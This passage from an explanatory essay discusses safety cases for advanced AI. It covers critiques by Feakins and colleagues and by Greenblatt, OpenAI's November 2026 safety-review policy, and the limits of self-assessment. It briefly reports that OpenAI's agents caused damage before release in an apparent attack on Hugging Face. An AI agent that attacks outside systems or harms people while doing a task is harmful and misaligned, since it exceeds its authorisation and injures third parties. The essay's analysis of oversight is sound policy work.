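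The proposal partly addresses a complaint by Feakins and colleagues that most safety cases for advanced AI focus on the decision to release a model. A developer who waits until then may have no argument for the model's safety except that tests found nothing wrong. OpenAI's agents caused the damage before any release, so a safety case written for release would have come too late.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, has a different objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod case suggests that both sides could be right, because the result depends on whether the people writing a safety case are free to conclude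 that the system is unsafe. An AI company that has spent heavily on a training run has a strong reason not to reach that conclusion.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was not sure the proposal would be enough but thought full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that models needed a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release.

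OpenAI also says that auditors should have enough access to check a safety case, that it will notify affected outsiders as soon as possible, and that it will publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents. Publication would give regulators and courts more information. However, OpenAI would still decide whether to accept a weak safety case, and the English hospitals show how easily organisations neglect even a legal duty when nobody outside checks.
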